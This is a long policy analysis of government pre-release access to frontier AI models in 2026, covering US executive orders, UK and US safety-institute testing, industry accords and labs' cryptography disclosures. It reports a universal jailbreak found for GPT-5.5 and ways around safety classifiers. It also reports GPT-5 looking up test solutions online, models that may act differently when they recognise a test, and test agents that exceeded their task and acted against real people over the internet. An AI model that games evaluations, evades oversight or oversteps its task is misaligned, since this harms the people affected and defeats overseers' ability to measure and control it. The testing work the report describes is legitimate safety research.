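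CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page. The page states that the center makes voluntary agreements and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not list the ability to speed up AI research among these risks, although that ability could bring the next capability jump sooner.

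### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to early access and gave the main role in it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that gathers signals intelligence and protects secret networks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build two things.

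The first was a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, were jointly responsible for it. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role in this part of the order.

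The second was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who will get early access.

Many news reports described the 30 days as coming before a public or wider release, but the order counts them back from the release to selected partners. Suppose a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 August. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on 2 May. Under the common reading, it would begin on 2 July, a month after the partners got the model.

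However, "up to" makes 30 days a maximum. Unless the framework sets a minimum, a company could give officials a covered model one day before releasing it to partners and still fit the wording. According to CyberScoop, an earlier draft from May would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed that version a few hours before the planned signing.

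For Claude Mythos Preview, a full 30-day access window before the partner release on 7 April would have opened on 8 March, 12 days after internal use began. A 90-day window would have opened on 7 January, nearly seven weeks before staff had the model, so Anthropic would have had to give officials an unfinished version or make its partners wait. That is a real drawback, particularly when the partners are repairing software that others might attack, and a reasonable argument for the shorter window.

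The order also indicates how the government might use the time. It sets up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models where appropriate. A month could be enough to fix some important systems, though probably not thousands of small ones.

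### Models that fall outside the order

Only cyber capability makes a model "covered" under the order. A model that made it much easier to design a dangerous virus, or that doubled the speed of AI research, would not qualify on those grounds. It might still qualify through its cyber capability, because a model that improves greatly at one technical task has probably improved at programming too, and so at hacking. CAISI can also test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. But a specialised biology model could stay well below the NSA's threshold, and the agreements would help only if its developer had signed one.

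A more serious limitation is that the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. If a company intends to keep a model for its own staff, the period of access never begins, even if the model would easily pass the NSA's cyber tests. This was probably true of OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face attack.

A developer could still ask the government to classify an internal model, because the order allows this for models "under development". Officials would then at least know that the model existed. But the request would have to come from the developer, which would have little reason to make it if it had nothing to release.

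The order leaves much of the rest to the framework, including the definition of a covered frontier model. Agencies finished the framework around the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would receive the details. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish them. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

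There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers or foreign governments knew the exact tests, they could train a model to do well on them or to fall just short of the threshold. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules on when access begins and which agencies receive the results. Publishing those rules would reveal nothing about how to attack a network, and without them Congress can't tell whether the framework covers internal models.

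TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the review applies only to closed models, meaning those whose developers tightly control access to them. That would exclude open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Early access would be especially useful for open-weight models because developers can't withdraw them after release.

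### The pause on CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

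The same report described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that deep cuts to agencies had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

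On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on Chinese models helps American businesses avoid insecure products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The pause was either short or partial. On 17 July, NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. That doesn't show whether CAISI could also publish findings on American models, because developers share those in confidence.

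The pause may have made little difference to federal officials, since they could still read the results. It mattered more to people who had relied on the public reports. Cal OES, for example, could have used a public CAISI report to spot an overly optimistic risk summary from a company. Outside experts also lost the chance to point out weaknesses in CAISI's methods.

### What happens if a company declines?

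Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for companies that refuse to take part. It also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. But the government has other powers over AI companies, and it used them within weeks of the signing.

In June, the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model on security grounds, as Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. It used an export control order, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored access only after weeks of negotiations. The administration issued the order even though Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI.

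The administration then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Gold's source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Officials had therefore formed a view of GPT-5.6's abilities before customers could use it, which is the purpose of early access.

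The framework did not exist at that stage, as OpenAI's executives pointed out at a briefing, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The article said that cooperating with the government no longer seemed "all that voluntary", and Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the order's reviews "nominally voluntary". In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

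In practice, a frontier lab that refused to show the US government a model before selling it would take a considerable commercial risk. The government could delay the launch and is also a large customer. Earlier in the year, it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

These forms of pressure are much weaker for a model a company does not want to sell. Officials have no launch to delay, and they may not know the model exists. In late June officials negotiated over GPT-5.6, which was about to go on sale, but there is no public evidence that they knew about the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack two weeks later.

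### Britain's access and the dispute with Washington

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Leading developers voluntarily let it test models before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

That access became uncertain in September 2026. Anthropic made its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, available only to a set of American organisations, which excluded UK AISI. This was part of a wider American policy. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

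A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing new models with partners, and that this policy had applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for British testing.

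The American position is understandable if a model can find flaws in government networks, because each additional tester could leak the model or its findings. But even a rule that US agencies test first can remove most of the benefit of early access for Britain. If US agencies use all 30 days before a release to partners, and UK AISI may start only when they finish, Britain would get the model on the same day as the partner companies, with no time to prepare. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the US framework.

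The restriction seems to have been brief. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters repeated the report but got no immediate response from the companies or Trump's representatives, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). No published document confirms the new policy or gives its terms.

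Only 17 days passed between the two newspaper reports, but the known intervals between a model's internal use and its announcement are one to six weeks. A company could have introduced a strong model internally and announced it while British testers were waiting. The dispute also exposed a risk specific to Britain. UK AISI needed the consent of both the developer and the developer's own government, so it could lose access even if the developer was willing to continue.

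### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, while the dispute with Britain was still open, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

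The accord had no firm dates until 3 December, when the companies and the leaders of the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". Each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

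The accord might eventually help officials find out about the internal models that the executive order misses, because an auditor inside a company could learn about a model long before any release. The auditor would have to examine such models and be allowed to tell officials about them. Neither an internal team nor a board review gives the government access to a model. The task force had also said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters. Officials could then learn about accidents sooner, but not about new capabilities.

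France led a separate effort with a wider membership, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States did not sign, so the promise to share alerts does not bind the government with the best access to American models.

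The three sets of commitments cover different companies:

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed | Signed |
| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not one of the six | Signed |
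| SpaceX, which owns xAI | May 2026, through xAI | Signed | Not known |
| Meta | Not named in NIST's announcements | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Not named in NIST's announcements | Signed | Not known |

Meta is the most significant company missing from the testing agreements. It develops frontier models and has promised under the accord to hire an auditor, but that does not replace testing by government scientists.

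### Is voluntary access good enough?

Voluntary agreements have been quick to set up. They gave US officials access in principle to OpenAI and Anthropic models from August 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. NIST presents the 2026 agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances. A legislature, by contrast, would struggle to revise a testing law every few months.

Cooperation can also give testers better material. Developers have supplied models with their safeguards removed, and their engineers can explain how to run them. A company compelled by law might hand over only what the law required. Europe's experience offers some support for this. The European Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos technology, while UK AISI, which relies on voluntary cooperation, tested GPT-6 Astra before launch. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Commission's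 power to demand access began only in August, and UK AISI had been building relationships with developers since 2023.

Relying on trust has limits, however, because a developer that shows officials a dangerous capability now knows that they may respond by restricting its product, as happened twice in June. That might be the right response, but it gives the next company a reason to share less or to share later. The executive order promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, which would ease worries about leaks but not about a blocked launch. The Congressional Research Service adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and warns that collecting sensitive details in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

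According to the same analysis, a voluntary system could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. A legal duty to take part would fix only the first of these problems, and even a compulsory 30-day window would open only when a company planned a release.

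## What can tests before release show, and what do they miss?

Officials with access to a model still have to find out what it can do. In 2026, UK AISI measured large rises in the hacking ability of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but in the best-documented cases the developer had already reached a similar conclusion. A test can miss a rise if its tasks are too easy or the testers have too little time. It also may not reveal much about a different version that the company uses internally.

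### How a government test works

The developer gives the testers a version of the model, often with reduced safeguards, and the testers set it tasks. To test cyber ability, UK AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation. UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks, to test whether the model can chain together dozens of steps.

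The testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They choose the instructions, the software tools and the amount of computation. UK AISI limits computation by setting a maximum number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes limits of 2.5 million tokens for easier challenges, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for ranges. UK AISI runs each task several times, because a model may solve it once and fail the next time.

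Scores can be misleading, so testers also read records of what the model did. NIST reports that CAISI checked results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online. Counting those as successes would have overstated the model's hacking ability.

Finally, the testers compare the results with those of earlier models and report to the developer, which may make changes in response. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies then strengthened them.

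### What would count as detecting a jump

Testers can detect a capability jump when a new model performs well above the trend of earlier models on the same tasks, so they need a record of past results. UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it has several generations to compare.

UK AISI tracks cyber ability with time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A new model that arrives three months after the previous best one should manage tasks about 1.3 times as long on the slower trend, or about 1.6 times as long on the faster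 one. If it managed tasks four times as long, testers could reasonably call that a jump.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, but UK AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time rise or the start of a steeper trend. A steeper trend would leave officials less time before the next dangerous ability.

### The tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

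UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, but the institute has not said how many days its testers had. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The more demanding test was The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so UK AISI couldn't judge how well it would attack industrial equipment.

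Mythos Preview clearly outperformed earlier models on the same tasks. However, the test ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. There is no public evidence that the test changed Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. The company attributed that decision to abilities it had found itself.

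CAISI does not appear to have published any report on Mythos Preview, so the American testing is much harder to assess. NIST's joint publication with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It compares models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

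UK AISI reported on 30 April that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at the hardest challenges and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today. In the same comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, although UK AISI had earlier published a score of 73% for it. Those two Mythos Preview scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, while the two models differ by only 2.8 points in this comparison, so these scores cannot show which model was better.

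Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar cyber scores, both above UK AISI's earlier trend, which suggests that two companies made large gains at about the same time. The similarity weakens any claim that Mythos Preview was unique. Sceptics in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) go further and treat it as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI produced a fix, but UK AISI could not verify it because of a configuration problem, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

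### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

After Mythos Preview, UK AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on this range with their cyber safeguards disabled.

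GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The table shows how often each model completed UK AISI's ranges in 2026:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not solved | No published result |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not solved | No published result |
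| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | No published result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not compared here | Not compared here | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not compared here | Not compared here | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not compared here | Not compared here | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI had a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, four days after testing ended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. It's not clear whether UK AISI's findings prompted either measure.

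UK AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. But a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI intended, and no security team was trying to stop them. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-designed network, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside or avoid detection.

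### Why a high score can hide a jump

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress barely raises their scores. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 85% and 97% on a benchmark. The scores rise by 25 points and then by 12, so progress appears to be slowing.

Now suppose that 60 of the tasks take a human expert up to one hour, another 25 take up to four hours, and another 12 take up to ten hours. The last three contain mistakes that make them impossible. In this simplified case, a model solves every valid task up to a certain length. The first model can handle one-hour tasks and the second can handle four-hour tasks. If the next model continues this fourfold trend, it will handle 16-hour tasks. But the benchmark has no valid task longer than ten hours:

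| Longest task the third model can handle | Gain over the second model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.5 times, below the trend | 97% |
| 16 hours | 4 times, on the trend | 97% |
| 200 hours | 50 times, a jump | 97% |

An official who saw only the score could not tell these three cases apart. Correcting the three faulty tasks would help little, because a better model could then gain at most three points, and luck alone could produce a difference that small on 100 tasks. Testers need harder tasks, and they need to run the earlier models on them too.

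Tests can miss large differences between models if the tasks are too easy. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on individual network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On Zero Energy, a harder task, Sol solved nothing and Astra solved every run it finished.

Zero Energy doesn't show the size of the gain either, because the scores went straight from the minimum to the maximum. It is already saturated as a pass-or-fail test of the strongest models, but UK AISI can still compare how long they take and how much they cost. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Time and cost can show progress after the success rate stops rising, but they don't show whether a model can solve harder problems.

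New tests can become saturated very quickly. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which the two governments had used in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material in training. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39% on it, which leaves room to measure later models.

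Saturation affects other subjects too. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The company's stronger internal mathematics model could therefore have beaten Astra by at most two percentage points on that tier, even though it solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success.

### When the company uses a different version

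A test result applies to the version tested. UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, about a month after the announcement. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

The improvement on The Last Ones could partly be luck. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed in six or more of ten attempts about 5% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely. An official who still relied on the April result would have underestimated the later model, which had the same name.

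Internal versions can also have different tools, more computation or fewer restrictions. Charnock and colleagues want developers to explain how internal models relate to public ones, for example whether one is a fine-tuned or distilled version of the other. A distilled model is usually a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. If testers receive only the smaller model, they may learn very little about what the larger one can do.

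Training may also continue while officials examine the version a company plans to sell. On 28 August, six days before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI restarted a large training run it had paused while preparing stricter security for future Astra versions. No test of the release version could have measured the results of that run. Officials would need to test again during training, but the access agreements described earlier focus mainly on releases.

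### What a short test can miss

UK AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model may be able to do more than it did in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve the range, but it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

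A short testing period limits how many times testers can learn from one attempt and try again. In four full days (96 hours), they could fit about six runs one after another at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, but only two at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours. Running many copies at once gives a better estimate of the success rate with one setup, but it doesn't give testers more chances to study a failure and improve the setup, which a company can keep doing for months.

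Some behaviour may also appear only during long, realistic tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only in wider internal use, after Anthropic's 24-hour review. The company had found it hard to test long tasks on connected systems in a short period. More testing time does not always help, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

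Testing can stop if it becomes unsafe. UK AISI disclosed in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and used internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber ability, went on sale during the pause. UK AISI contributed some results to the model's system card, but it published the Zero Energy results nearly three months after the launch.

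UK AISI responded to the incident with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These precautions are sensible but can make a test less realistic. The models had no internet access on Zero Energy, for instance, whereas a real attacker could let a model search for technical information or download new tools.

### Hacking tests and AI research ability

Most of the detailed government results from 2026 are about hacking. A model could become much better at AI research without improving as much on these tests. A cyber range has a clear goal, and it is obvious when the model has reached it. But researchers often have to choose which question is worth studying and decide whether an ambiguous result justifies another expensive experiment.

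Hacking and research abilities overlap. Both need programming, planning and persistence, and the Astra models' experiments on Zero Energy looked a lot like research. A sudden rise in hacking ability is therefore a good reason to check for a rise in research ability, but a poor measure of how large that rise is. Mythos Preview made what Anthropic called a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, but the company judged that the model had not doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

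Biological tests have a similar limitation. A model might learn more biology and give much better advice on handling a virus without getting any better at designing AI training methods. It might also improve at AI research while its biology score stays the same. An agency that wants warning of faster AI development has to test models' ability to do AI research directly.

Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software work. Both are hard to run reliably and need a lot of compute. They may also be close to saturation for the strongest models.

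### What governments can test that companies cannot

Government testers can use secret knowledge that companies lack, which matters most for weapons. A company's biologists may not know whether a model has reproduced a classified method, or whether its suggestion would overcome a secret defence. Government specialists could check, and the CAISI agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

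The public evidence for this advantage is mostly indirect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped UK AISI with Zero Energy and reviewed its design. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), so its staff can draw on experience of real attacks that an AI company may never have seen. However, UK AISI has not said that Zero Energy used classified information.

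Governments can also compare unreleased models from competing companies on the same private tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, cannot normally test each other's unreleased models. An agency with access to both companies' models could notice that one company had moved well ahead, even if each reported steady progress.

No published case shows government testers using secret knowledge to find a jump in capability that the developer had missed. Such a finding might well stay secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence against the argument. With Astra, OpenAI was ahead of UK AISI. OpenAI's preliminary tests in August could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level, and on 1 September the company concluded that it had. UK AISI published its supporting results on 1 December.

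Independent confirmation still gave officials a reason to act that did not depend on OpenAI's word. Two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, the NCSC responded with a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

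## Could intelligence agencies or insiders reveal what companies do not report?

Intelligence agencies and insiders can sometimes tell officials about a capability jump that a company has not reported, but both are limited sources. US law largely stops intelligence agencies from spying on American companies to find out what their models can do, so most of what the agencies know about domestic labs probably comes from the labs themselves. Employees know much more, but the law protects only some of them, and mainly when they report danger or lawbreaking, which a capability jump may not involve.

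### What agencies may collect about American companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a company's private areas without consent. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime, and training a powerful model is not a crime. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but only where a statute authorizes them. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI.

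The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretaps and similar intelligence surveillance inside the United States. To target an American company, the government generally has to show a special court probable cause that the company is a foreign power or an agent of one. A lab would not meet that test just by training a better model in secret. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 so that agencies could collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Agencies may not use it to target an American company, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the company's messages.

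Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the general rules for intelligence agencies. It treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons". Agencies may collect information about them only in listed categories, which include public information, information given with consent, and foreign intelligence. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country in order to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons. If a Californian company trains a model in Texas and uses it in San Francisco, those are plainly domestic activities. The order also restricts undercover participation in American organisations, so the NSA could not simply have an analyst take a job at a lab to gather information.

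These rules depend heavily on the purpose of the collection, so an agency can sometimes learn about a lab by accident. If a Chinese official emails a colleague about a stolen American model, the NSA may lawfully read the email while targeting the official. The FBI may investigate a suspected foreign spy at a lab and could learn a good deal about the lab's work in the process. But an agency would learn about a capability jump this way only if a foreign government already knew about it.

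An agency needs no warrant for information that a company hands over, which can happen through contracts or security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which put the companies' engineers in regular contact with defence officials. An agency that helps a lab keep out foreign hackers also has to know roughly what the hackers might want. The NSA has a unit for this kind of cooperation, the Super Intelligence Security Center, and it also runs the classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities.

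These contacts may show officials more than the public record suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The article doesn't name the models, explain how the NSA got access to them, or suggest that the agency discovered a model that its developer had hidden.

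### The cryptography disclosures

Late in 2026 it emerged that several labs had told the government about a dangerous new ability months earlier, apparently without any legal duty to do so. The ability concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies said they had "promptly reported" them to the US government.

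VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. By his account, the officials learned about a growing ability as well as particular flaws.

The government then asked the companies to stop. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused the work (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026), but VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every lab did.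 The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but says both companies have restricted access to the findings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Frontier labs and the administration begin private talks |
| October | Anthropic's cryptography research is on hold by this month, according to one of Reuters' sources |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a near standstill |
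| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on newer, quantum-resistant encryption |
| 2 December | US agencies say publicly that AI companies have disclosed discoveries |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports the NSA's request for a pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules |

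The official warnings were hard to interpret. In a statement with two other agencies on 2 December, the NSA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so a flaw that nobody can exploit today still matters for long-term secrets.

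Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected algorithms, so outside experts had to guess. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had told operators of classified networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. One specialist inferred from that guidance an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. Soghoian (2026) describes this and other guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, and says he understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve mathematics, fell sharply that week.

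### Would companies disclose a different capability?

The case is good evidence that companies will sometimes report a dangerous capability voluntarily. California's SB 53 would not have required an incident report, because finding a mathematical weakness is not one of its four kinds of critical safety incident. The companies also told agencies with relevant expertise, whereas an SB 53 report would have gone to Cal OES, a disaster agency.

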